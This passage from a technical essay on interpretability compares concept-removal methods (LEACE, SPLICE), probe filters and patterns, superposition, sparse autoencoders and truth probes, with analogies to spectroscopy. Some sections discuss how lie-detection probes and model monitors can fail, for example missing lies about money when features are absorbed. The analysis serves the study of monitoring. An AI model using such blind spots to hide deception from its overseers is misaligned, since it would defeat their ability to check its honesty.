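where ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the proportions with a tube among patients with and without the diagnosis, and μ₁ and μ₀ are their mean activations. The last term points along the task direction. It is zero if the concept is equally common in both groups. Measuring the same apple at every temperature guarantees that, and a collection of real biographies does not.

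He and colleagues therefore remove only the covariance within each diagnosis. This kept the linear probe's AUROC at 0.865 and left the tube about as detectable as before, at 0.767. The change helps only when concept and task are strongly associated. Across 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, the loss in task performance fell clearly in the most strongly associated third and rose very slightly in the least associated third.

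Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, offered a different remedy, SPLICE. Like LEACE, it projects the activations so that their covariance with the concept becomes zero. Among the projections that do this, LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least, whereas SPLICE chooses one that leaves their covariance with the task exactly as it was. They tested it on the last layer of Llama models with prompts about professions, measuring the odds that the model continues with "he" rather than "she". Some professions are male by stereotype, like plumber, and others by definition, like waiter as opposed to waitress. The table gives the factor by which the odds rise for each unit of the stereotype score or the definition score.

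| Model | Projection | Stereotype | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

SPLICE keeps more of the definitional gender in both models. In Llama 2 it overshoots, raising the value from 15.71 to 24.27, so preserving a covariance evidently does not always preserve behaviour. Holsteg and colleagues also report that the method sometimes fails in the middle layers.

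They proved that if someone retrains a linear classifier without a penalty after the projection, every method that removes the same direction gives identical predictions. The choice between LEACE and SPLICE therefore matters only for frozen models and penalised probes. He and colleagues confirmed this on the X-rays, where the results for retrained linear readers differed by at most 0.009. Their theorem also shows that SPLICE is not a full solution, because a projection that equalises the overall means and keeps the task signal must leave the concept linearly readable within at least one of the task's classes.

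### Matched pairs and neutral text

Changing one word is the closest counterpart to warming an apple. Ravfogel and colleagues compared their learned directions with ten differences between paired words, such as "woman" and "man" or "daughter" and "son". A classifier could still sort words by gender with 80.7 per cent accuracy after they removed the ten differences, but with only 54.4 per cent accuracy after they removed ten learned directions. They concluded that gender is encoded in many ways that people would not think of, which may be true. But the labels covered thousands of words that lean male or female for any reason, so the learned directions presumably include topics and occupations associated with gender. Removing the paired-word differences takes out less information but is more likely to take out gender alone.

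Researchers can also estimate the disturbance from text in which the target is absent. Anthropic did this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. To get a vector for each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over stories about that emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. These vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers computed the principal components of activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and projected the top components, enough to explain half the variance, out of the emotion vectors.

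The neutral transcripts serve the same purpose as the three hours before the rat's glucose infusion, and they have the same limitation. The projection does not remove a confounder that appears only in emotional stories, such as a dramatic style, because neutral text doesn't contain it. The projection also removes the leading components of neutral text even when an emotion shares them, so a mild state like calm could lose more of its vector than terror does.

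## Planted image artefacts: why a probe's weights are not the concept's direction

LEACE uses one vector to measure a concept in an activation and a different one to remove it. Many researchers use a single vector for both. They train a probe to read a concept, then steer the model along the probe's weights. Brain researchers had made a similar mistake by treating a classifier's weights as a map of where in the brain a mental process takes place. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained why such maps can mislead.

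### Filters and patterns

A filter is the set of weights used to read a quantity from the recorded signals, and a pattern is how those signals change when the quantity rises by one unit. In a chemist's terms, the filter is the regression vector and the pattern is the pure spectrum. Haufe and colleagues note that which one to use depends on the purpose. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern to learn where a brain function originates, while a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs a good filter.

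Suppose that two sensors give the readings

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d,

where s is now the amount of the target and d is a disturbance. The weights (1, −1) recover the target exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. But one more unit of the target raises only the first reading, so the pattern is (1, 0). The second sensor receives nothing from the target, yet its weight is as large as the first sensor's, because the filter needs it to cancel the disturbance. The negative weight at the third wavelength in the wheat example arose in the same way.

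The difference matters for steering. Adding (1, −1) to the readings lowers x₂ by 1, which means the disturbance falls by 1. Since x₁ still rises by 1, the target must rise by 2. Steering along the filter therefore changes both quantities, whereas adding (1, 0) raises the target by 1 and leaves the disturbance unchanged.

If the filter's output is uncorrelated with the rest of the signal, a researcher can recover the pattern from the filter w and the covariance matrix Σₓ of the data:

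a = Σₓw / var(wᵀx).

Each entry is the covariance between one reading and the filter's output, divided by the variance of that output. If s and d in the example are independent, with variances v and u, the rows of Σₓ are (v + u, u) and (u, u), so Σₓw is (v, 0). Dividing by the output's variance, v, gives (1, 0). Brain researchers routinely use this conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* (2026) applies it to magnetic recordings because the raw weights can also be nonzero at places with no relevant signal, where they only cancel noise.

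The conversion gives the wrong pattern when the target and the disturbance are correlated. If both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the filter (1, −1) still returns s exactly, but the conversion gives the pattern (1.5, 0.5), which includes half a unit of the disturbance. For a least-squares probe with two classes, the conversion returns the direction of the difference in means, which also includes everything else that differs between the classes.

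### Timestamps, brightness and cartoon birds

With an image model, an experimenter can plant a concept and observe how it changes the activations, whereas nobody knows the true pattern of a mental process in a brain recording. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to compare two kinds of concept activation vector, the usual name for a concept direction in image models. Most researchers use the weights of a linear classifier, often a support vector machine (SVM), as the vector. Pahde and colleagues proposed using the pattern instead, which for a concept that is either present or absent is the difference between the mean activations with and without it.

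They planted concepts in three sets of images:

- **Skin photographs:** 25,331 images of eight kinds of skin lesion, with a timestamp added to 1 per cent of the melanomas.
- **Hand X-rays:** 12,611 images in five age groups, with the brightness raised in 20 per cent of one group.
- **Cartoon birds:** ten classes, each defined by one body part, such as a yellow beak of a particular shape, while the other parts varied at random.

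The researchers found the true direction by running the same image with and without the concept and subtracting one activation from the other. They tested VGG16, an image network with 13 convolutional layers, on all three datasets. At every layer, the difference in means was closer to the true direction than the SVM's weights were, although the SVM's weights more accurately separated images with the concept from those without it.

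The first result follows partly from how the test defines the true direction. The definition is an average of many paired differences, which is itself a difference in means, so it favours the difference-in-means estimator. It is still the right definition for steering, which aims to reproduce the effect of adding the concept.

The difference in means was also much less sensitive to labelling mistakes. If some of the images labelled as having the timestamp are ordinary images without it, the difference in means gets shorter but keeps its direction. The classifiers' vectors quickly moved away from the true direction as mistakes increased.

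Pahde and colleagues also derived how far a disturbance turns the weights in two dimensions. The concept moves activations along (1, 0), a disturbance moves them along (sin τ, cos τ), and each coordinate has independent noise with variance σ². Among weights that respond equally to the concept, those with the least variance are

(1, −sin τ · cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)).

At 45 degrees without other noise, this gives (1, −1), as in the two-sensor example. With a noise variance of 0.5, it gives (1, −0.5), because cancelling the disturbance completely would add too much noise from the second coordinate.

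A change of units also affects the pattern and the weights in opposite ways. Multiplying one coordinate of the activations by 1,000 multiplies the corresponding entry of the pattern by 1,000, but divides the corresponding weight of an unpenalised logistic regression by 1,000.

### Using the vectors to test and correct a model

TCAV tests whether a concept influences a model's decisions. It measures how often a small step along the concept vector would raise a class's score, so a result of 0.5 means no consistent influence. Each cartoon bird's class depends on one part, so that part must influence the model. TCAV gave the clearest possible result for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, another image network, when the concept vector was the difference in means. It understated the influence when the vector came from a classifier's weights, even though most of those classifiers were over 90 per cent accurate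 on new images. For a third network, ResNet18, every vector gave the clearest possible result.

The researchers then tried to stop the models from using the planted artefacts. They fine-tuned each model with a penalty on the squared sensitivity of its output to movement along the concept vector, then tested it on images that all had the artefact. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the best of four kinds of classifier in each row.

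| Model | Artefact | Before correction | Best classifier weights | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Brightness | 50 | 70 | 75 |
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 28 | 37 | 69 |
| ResNet50 | Brightness | 48 | 55 | 59 |
| ResNet50 | Timestamp | 51 | 69 | 71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 46 | 75 | 75 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 55 | 67 | 72 |
| Vision transformer | Brightness | 38 | 62 | 61 |
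| Vision transformer | Timestamp | 67 | 72 | 73 |

The large advantage comes from one case, the timestamp in VGG16. There, the share of the model's decision that an attribution method traced to the timestamp fell from 62 to 26 per cent, but only to 54 per cent with the best classifier weights. In the vision transformer, the architecture closest to language models, the two kinds of vector did about equally well.

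The skin photographs also contain real artefacts, such as plasters. Using the difference in means to correct VGG16 for plasters raised its accuracy on images with pasted-in plasters from 75 to 79 per cent. Using the best classifier weights instead raised it to 78 per cent.

The difference in means can also remove too much. In an earlier version of *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), using it to correct a ResNet18 for the timestamp raised accuracy on stamped images from 54 to 73 per cent, but lowered it on clean images from 84 to 76. Correcting with the classifiers' vectors kept clean accuracy at 82 per cent or higher. For brightness in the same network, logistic regression corrected better than the difference in means (74 against 67 per cent). The paper suggests this might be due to other useful signals correlated with the artefact.

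On balance, the evidence favours filters for measuring and patterns for steering. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier weights for deciding whether a concept is present. The birth-year probes in Llama 2 support using patterns to steer a language model, since the probe that worked for changing answers was the ridge regression, whose penalty turns the weights towards the pattern.

### Neckties that bring moustaches

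The difference in means includes everything that is more common in one class than in the other. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, neckties and moustaches often occur together, so their vectors overlap. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, tried to separate such vectors after training the image model. They start from the differences in means and adjust all the vectors together to minimise

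(error of the patterns) + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

The rows of C are the concept vectors, so CCᵀ contains their cosines. The second term is zero when every vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. After 300 rounds of adjustment, the vectors were almost perpendicular and distinguished images with each concept from images without it almost as well as before. This ability collapsed when α was very large.

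Steering an image generator along the ordinary necktie vector added moustaches and glasses as well as a tie, while steering along the adjusted vector added only the tie. The evidence is a set of example pictures, without counts.

The researchers measured side effects in a second test. They added a timestamp to 40 per cent of the photographs of blond people and 0.5 per cent of the others, and trained VGG16 to recognise blond hair. They also placed a white box in half of the images with a timestamp and in 10 per cent of those without one. Subtracting the ordinary timestamp vector from the activations made the model slightly more accurate on stamped images but much less accurate on clean ones. With the adjusted vector, the model did well on both.

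The planted proportions suggest why. If the signals add, the ordinary timestamp vector contains the timestamp's pattern plus 0.4 times the box's pattern, because the box is 40 percentage points more common in stamped images. It also contains some of the pattern for blond hair, which the model needs for its task. If about 15 per cent of the faces are blond, as in CelebA as a whole, then 93 per cent of stamped images and 10 per cent of the others show blond hair, so the vector includes about 0.84 times that pattern.

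However, making all vectors perpendicular removes every overlap, and some overlap may be real, like the cosine of 0.60 between the spectra of ethanol and gasoline. If two concepts vary independently and their true patterns have that cosine, the patterns lie 53 degrees apart, and the difference in means finds both correctly. Forcing them to 90 degrees would turn each about 18 degrees away from its true direction. When labels exist for all the concepts, it is safer to regress the activations on all the labels at once, which estimates each pattern with the other concepts held fixed and requires no assumption about angles. Chemists who know every amount in their mixtures can estimate pure spectra the same way.

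### One filter and one pattern for each concept

One concept's filter has to be perpendicular to the other concepts' patterns. Suppose an activation is a sum of patterns sᵢ, each multiplied by an amount αᵢ. A filter wᵢ recovers αᵢ if wᵢᵀsᵢ = 1 and wᵢᵀsⱼ = 0 for every other concept j. The net analyte signal meets the second condition by construction, even when the patterns overlap.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks*, call the pattern the encoding direction and the filter the decoding direction. Their method learns both for many concepts without labels. It groups activations by direction to find the filters, then estimates the matching patterns from the filters and the activations. It also uses the network's weights, by favouring filters whose concept predictions are uncertain in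 the region of activation space where the network's prediction is uncertain.

The method recovered the known pairs in synthetic data, and on real image networks the filters mostly responded to concepts people could recognise. Doumanoglou and colleagues recommend the filter for interpreting what an activation contains, the pattern for testing whether a concept influences the output, and either or both for removing a concept. However, a method without labels may not find the particular concept a researcher wants. When Pahde and colleagues tried a different unsupervised method on the timestamp, its best direction was closer to the true direction than the SVM's weights were, but further from it than the difference in means.

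### What has to vary within each class

A third estimator combines the difference in means, Δ, with Σ, the covariance of the activations after subtracting from each the mean of its own class.

| Estimator | Formula | What it estimates | Better suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Δ | Pattern | Steering |
| Classifier weights | Depends on the classifier and its penalty | Filter | Measuring |
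| Covariance-weighted difference | Σ⁻¹Δ | Filter | Measuring |

Statisticians know the last formula as linear discriminant analysis. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark use it in a version of their "mass-mean probe", which uses a language model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. Ralf Marbach's "science-based calibration" and the spectral Wiener filter for glucose apply it to spectra, with the known spectrum of the analyte in place of Δ. An unpenalised least-squares probe trained on two classes points in the same direction, so the formula also shows what such a probe does to an interferent.

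Suppose that one interferent with the pattern p varies within each class with variance τ², and that every coordinate also has independent noise with variance σ². Then

Σ⁻¹Δ ∝ Δ − k·(pᵀΔ/‖p‖²)·p, with k = τ²‖p‖²/(σ² + τ²‖p‖²).

The term (pᵀΔ/‖p‖²)·p is the part of Δ that lies along the interferent, and k is the fraction of that part that the weighting removes. When the interferent varies much more than the noise, k approaches 1 and the weights approach the net analyte signal. When the interferent never varies within a class, k is 0 and the weights are the difference in means.

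In the wheat section's example, the target has the spectrum (3, 4, 0) and the interferent (1, 0, 0). Suppose that samples with the target also contain, on average, one more unit of the interferent, so that Δ is (4, 4, 0), and that the noise variance is 1. The last column gives the reading from one unit of interferent as a fraction of the reading from one unit of target.

| Interferent's variance within each class | Share removed (%) | Weights point along | Response to interferent |
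|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (4, 4, 0) | 0.143 |
| 1 | 50 | (2, 4, 0) | 0.091 |
| 9 | 90 | (0.4, 4, 0) | 0.023 |
| 99 | 99 | (0.04, 4, 0) | 0.002 |

The first row is a case of perfect correlation, like the one in the wheat section, and no probe can resolve it. The same problem arises for truth probes when truth never varies separately from some other property.

This problem affects Marbach's method less because the chemist can measure the analyte's spectrum on its own. The chemist can then use (3, 4, 0) instead of (4, 4, 0), and an interferent that stayed constant during calibration causes errors only if it changes later. Nobody can measure lying separately from everything else in a text, so Δ has to come from labelled examples and also includes whatever else distinguishes them.

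A filter can therefore cancel a confounder that varies within the classes, even if it is more common in one of them, provided there are enough examples to estimate Σ. A pattern computed as an uncorrected difference in means is free of the confounder only if the confounder's average is the same in both classes. Erogullari and colleagues placed a white box in 50 per cent of stamped images and 10 per cent of the others, so a filter could cancel it, but the difference in means would include it. If they had placed the box in half of each group, a filter could still have cancelled it and the difference in means would have been free of it.

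## Small networks that store more concepts than they have dimensions

A filter can cancel an interferent only if the target has some signal outside the space that the interferents span. Chemists can usually count on this because a spectrum may have hundreds of wavelengths, while far fewer substances vary in a gasoline sample. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, but the model may represent many more concepts than that. If the patterns of the other concepts span the whole space, the target's net analyte signal is zero.

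The three-wavelength example shows how this happens. The target has the spectrum (3, 4, 0), and the interferents (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) leave it a selectivity of 0.57. Now add a third interferent with the spectrum (0, 0, 1). It doesn't overlap with the target at all, but the three interferents together can imitate the target:

(3, 4, 0) = 3·(1, 0, 0) + 4·(0, 1, 1) − 4·(0, 0, 1).

A sample with one unit of target and four units of the third interferent gives the reading (3, 4, 4), and a sample with three units of the first interferent, four of the second and no target gives the same reading. No method, linear or otherwise, can use the readings to tell these two samples apart.

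The target can still be estimated, because a net signal of zero means only that no set of weights ignores all the interferents at once. If the interferents' amounts vary independently with a variance of 1 and the readings contain no noise, the least-squares weights point along (3, 8, −4), and their typical error is 1/√41, or 0.16 units of target. The error is small because the interferents rarely depart from their averages by 3, 4 and −4 units at the same time. A better instrument would not reduce this error, which grows in proportion to the spread of the interferents' amounts.

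Knowing that few substances occur together would help much more. The two samples with the reading (3, 4, 4) each contain two substances. If no sample contained more than one substance, every reading would be a multiple of one of the four spectra, and three wavelengths would be enough to measure all four substances.

### Five concepts in two dimensions

In 2022, a group at Anthropic and Harvard showed that small neural networks can learn to exploit this. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted to explain why many neurons in language models respond to unrelated things. Their hypothesis, called superposition, was that a network represents more features (their word for concepts) than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. They tested it on artificial data, so they knew every feature in advance. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability,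 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the features x into fewer dimensions and then reconstructed them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the pattern of one feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusted W and b to minimise the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

With five features and two dimensions, how the network stored the features depended on how often they were zero. When they were never zero, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When they were zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, a network never gained from storing more features than it had dimensions.

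A single opposite pair shows why the ReLU matters. Suppose the network stores two features in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂, where each is 0 or 1. Both have zero selectivity in Lorber's sense, since they lie along the same line. If only the first is present, the reading for the second is −1, which the ReLU turns into the correct value, 0. The network makes a mistake only when both are present, because they cancel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate how well this works when each feature is present independently with probability p. The ReLU readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or 95 per cent when p is 0.05. The best linear probe explains 50 per cent, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a concept.

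The same reasoning applies at a more realistic size. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions stores 100,000 concepts. For d patterns of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps between different patterns must add up to at least d(d − m)/m. If the concepts are spread as evenly as this bound allows, the typical cosine between two of them is only 0.015, yet no concept has any net analyte signal. If 20 other concepts are present at equal strength, their overlaps with the target typically add up to √20 × 0.015, or about 0.07 of the target's own signal, so a threshold halfway between "absent" and "present" would almost never give the wrong answer.

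Over all texts, a linear estimate would explain only about 4 per cent of the variance of such a concept (4,096/100,000), because the concept is so rare that small disturbances in thousands of other texts together outweigh its signal. So a concept can have zero selectivity and very low explained variance and still be detected nearly perfectly. The calculation is optimistic, because concepts in a real model are unlikely to be spread evenly, and a target may overlap much more with its closest related concepts.

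### Counting only the interferents that vary

Since absent concepts cause no interference in these models, a researcher could leave them out of the projection, so that the matrix S contains only the concepts that vary in the texts of interest. In the three-wavelength example, leaving out an interferent that stays constant restores the net signal.

| Interferents that vary | Net signal | Selectivity |
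|---|---|---|
| First and second | (0, 2, −2) | 0.57 |
| First and third | (0, 4, 0) | 0.80 |
| Second and third | (3, 0, 0) | 0.60 |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

This helps only if concepts that occur together have reasonably separate patterns, as they did in the toy models that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022. When features were always present or absent together, the networks gave them perpendicular directions if there was room and placed them side by side if there was not. With still less room, two features a and b collapsed into the single direction (a + b)/√2, and the difference between them was lost. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions.

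One network had ten dimensions and two sets of ten features. The features in each set always occurred together. Their patterns were nearly perpendicular within a set but overlapped between sets, so a feature had a selectivity near 1 against the nine others in its set and zero against all nineteen other features. Elhage and colleagues suggested that if real networks behave this way, researchers could choose a suitable set of inputs and analyse it as if there were no superposition.

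Later toy models are less encouraging. Shi and colleagues describe networks in which correlated features reinforce one another, because each helps to reconstruct the others. These networks grouped related features into clusters when dimensions were scarce or training penalised large weights. Concepts that often occur together would then have the least net signal to separate them, though these are the concepts for which a probe needs it most. This would resemble the cage of covariance in milk, except that the model itself would have created the overlap.

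Restricting the projection also makes a probe unreliable on other texts. In the second row of the table, the weights are (0, 0.25, 0). If a new text contains four units of the second interferent and none of the target, the probe outputs one unit of the target. The outlier check that chemists use would not necessarily detect this, because the target and the two known interferents span all three dimensions, so any reading fits the model perfectly. The check is more likely to work on real activations, where a few hundred labelled texts leave most of the dimensions unused.

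Chemists face the same choice between one global calibration and several local ones. According to Spectroscopy's tutorial, a wider range of interferents can shrink the net signal until it approaches the noise, and a global calibration is then no longer feasible. A dairy laboratory could fit one calibration to all milk or a separate one to each breed of cow. The local calibrations would have fewer interferents to cancel, but each would need its own samples, and someone would have to know which breed a new sample came from. The farmer knows the breed, but a system that monitors a language model would have to sort texts automatically, and a conversation can change subject halfway through.

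### Sparse autoencoders as a library of signals

Even a restricted projection requires the patterns of the concepts that vary, and nobody has measured those one by one. A sparse autoencoder, a network with one hidden layer that is often much wider than its input, might supply them. Its encoder turns an activation into a list of feature values, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each value by a fixed vector and adding the results. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping most feature values at zero.

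The decoder's vectors are candidate patterns, and the encoder's weights are the matching filters. If the decoder's vectors corresponded to real concepts, a researcher could find the features that vary in a set of texts, collect their decoder vectors as the columns of S, and compute a target's net signal as chemists do from known spectra. No published study appears to have done this for a language model, so the only support for the idea is the algebra that the two problems share.

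It also depends on the library being correct, which a good reconstruction does not establish. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment with autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

*Feature Hedging* (2025) used toy data to show that an autoencoder with too few features merges concepts that occur together. In one case, the autoencoder had a single feature for two concepts, and the second concept appeared only when the first did. The loss was lowest when the feature pointed between the first concept and the sum of the two. When the concepts were anticorrelated, the feature included a negative amount of the second one, and a stronger sparsity penalty did not help. An autoencoder with enough features recovered both concepts correctly.

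A short calculation suggests how large the effect can be. Suppose both patterns have length 1 and are perpendicular, and the second concept appears in half of the texts that contain the first. The single direction that best reconstructs the data is the first pattern plus 0.62 times the second. The simplest supervised method, which takes the difference in means between texts with and without the first concept, includes only 0.5 times the second pattern, so the autoencoder would contaminate the target more in this case. Nobody knows how many features would be enough for a real model.

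An autoencoder with enough features can still make a different error, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024 and called absorption. If a specific concept always implies a general one, the autoencoder can represent both with one feature that stores their sum, instead of using two. A feature for words that begin with S may then fail to activate on "short", because the feature for "short" already includes the pattern for the initial letter.

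Absorption would be particularly harmful to a net signal. Let t be the pattern of lying and q the pattern of lying about money, again perpendicular and of length 1. Every text with q also contains t, so the autoencoder may store t + q as one feature. A researcher who treats this feature as an interferent and projects it out of t is left with (t − q)/2. The selectivity falls only from 1 to 0.71, but the filter gives exactly zero on every text that contains t and q in equal amounts, so the probe would miss all such lies about money.

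In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built from autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 classification datasets, including cases with little data or wrong labels. The autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage. This is unsurprising, since ordinary probes can be trained without knowing the other concepts' directions, just as inverse calibration doesn't need the interferents' spectra. A library of those directions would be more useful for finding out which other concepts a probe responds to.

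### When the logarithms add

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, approached the library from theory, by asking what a model trained to predict the next token should represent. They assumed that hidden concepts generate both the text so far and the next token. They then derived an approximate formula for the activation f(x) of a text x:

f(x) ≈ A · log p(concepts | x) + b.

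Each column of A is the pattern for one value of a concept, such as past tense. The derivation requires that next tokens vary enough, that the text almost determines its concepts, and that no single next token changes the probabilities of the concepts much. Under these conditions, the logarithms of probabilities add up. Similarly, absorbances add up in a spectrometer because absorbance is a logarithm of the transmitted light.

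If the formula holds, a concept can interfere strongly in texts that never contain it. In an autoencoder, an absent concept has the value 0 and contributes nothing. In the formula, the value is the logarithm of the concept's probability, so a concept that is certainly present has the value 0 and an absent one has a large negative value. If the probability of an absent concept is one in a thousand in one text and one in a million in another, its contribution changes by 6.9 times its pattern. A rise from 50 per cent to certainty changes it by only 0.7 times its pattern. A hand-picked list of the concepts present would miss such absent interferents, but a covariance matrix measured on the texts of interest would include them.

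Liu and colleagues built an autoencoder that imposes sparsity on the probabilities instead of their logarithms. They tested 12 versions on Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, using pairs of texts that differ in one concept, and report advantages over ordinary sparse autoencoders. They acknowledge that when concepts outnumber dimensions, several sparse solutions may fit equally well, and some may fit noise. Their method may produce a better library, but it cannot restore a concept's net signal when that signal is zero.

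### Neurons that mostly have one job

Late in 2026, several researchers questioned the observation that had motivated the toy models. A neuron is one hidden unit in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a type of block in a language model's layers. When a neuron activates, it adds a multiple of its fixed output vector to the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer. Most probes read the residual stream.

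In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the shares depend on what counts as one job.

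In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates in texts about the biblical evangelist John and in texts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and it adds the token "John" both times. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

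These findings make neurons a serious alternative library. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. The neurons' output vectors are the model's own weights, so they don't have to be estimated by a second network, which could introduce errors such as hedging.

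Mixed neurons and overlapping patterns are different things, so clean neurons do not by themselves give a concept any net signal in the residual stream. Shi and colleagues explain that rotating two perpendicular patterns by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts, yet the patterns still don't overlap. Conversely, each neuron may respond to only one concept while the neurons' output vectors overlap heavily. A single layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, but the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the layer's output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, makes the same distinction, expecting this kind of compression in the residual stream but not among the neurons.

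The number of neurons active at once matters more for a probe. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need per token to stay within the same limit on the loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but their number rose about twentyfold. The residual stream is only about eight times as wide in the largest model (5,376 dimensions against 640), so that model needs more neurons per dimension. Many of these neurons presumably add related things, so their count doesn't measure the number of concepts. Still, it gives no reason to expect interference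 to disappear as models grow.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons as detectors and as steering vectors. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. An output vector can be a good pattern without any labels, but a good filter depends on information about the interferents, which labelled examples provide.

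## True statements and negated statements: separating two concepts by the design of the data

Labelled examples help a researcher cancel an interferent only if the interferent varies separately from the target. Dairy chemists have to work with the milk that cows produce, but a researcher who studies a language model can write any sentence. Early research on truth in language models made little use of this freedom, and adding the word "not" to statements was enough to disrupt its probes.

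In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes, which are small neural networks, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. The probes also worked on topics outside their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt them for LLaMA 30B. On scientific facts, a topic left out of training, the probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. On negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37 to 41 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature other than truth that correlates with it in the training statements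 but not more generally.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested that the feature might be close association. Paris is closely associated with France whether a sentence says that Paris is in France or denies it, so association indicates truth in affirmative sentences and falsehood in negated ones. They also measured a related confounder, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. The logarithm of this probability correlated with truth at 0.85 for statements about cities and at −0.63 for their negations. For statements about Spanish translations and their negations, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89.

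### One label, two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the puzzle into a calibration problem. (Boaz Nadler had also co-written the 2005 analysis of classical least squares in the section on wheat.) They modelled the activation at the end of a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector μ is the mean activation for the topic. Negated statements have their own mean, which absorbs the effect of the word "not" itself. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

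| Statement | τ | p | τ·p | Activation minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |

The product τ·p is +1 whenever the sentence would be true with any "not" removed, so t_P could well be the direction that represents the close association Marks and Tegmark describe.

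In the first two rows, τ and τ·p are always equal, so a researcher can find only the sum t_G + t_P from affirmative statements, however many they collect. Negated statements alone give only the difference t_G − t_P. With both kinds, the researcher can find t_G as half the sum of these two vectors and t_P as half their difference.

The algebra also shows when a probe reverses. Suppose that a probe trained on affirmative statements projects activations onto t_G + t_P. Its response to truth in negated statements is then proportional to

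(t_G + t_P)ᵀ(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖².

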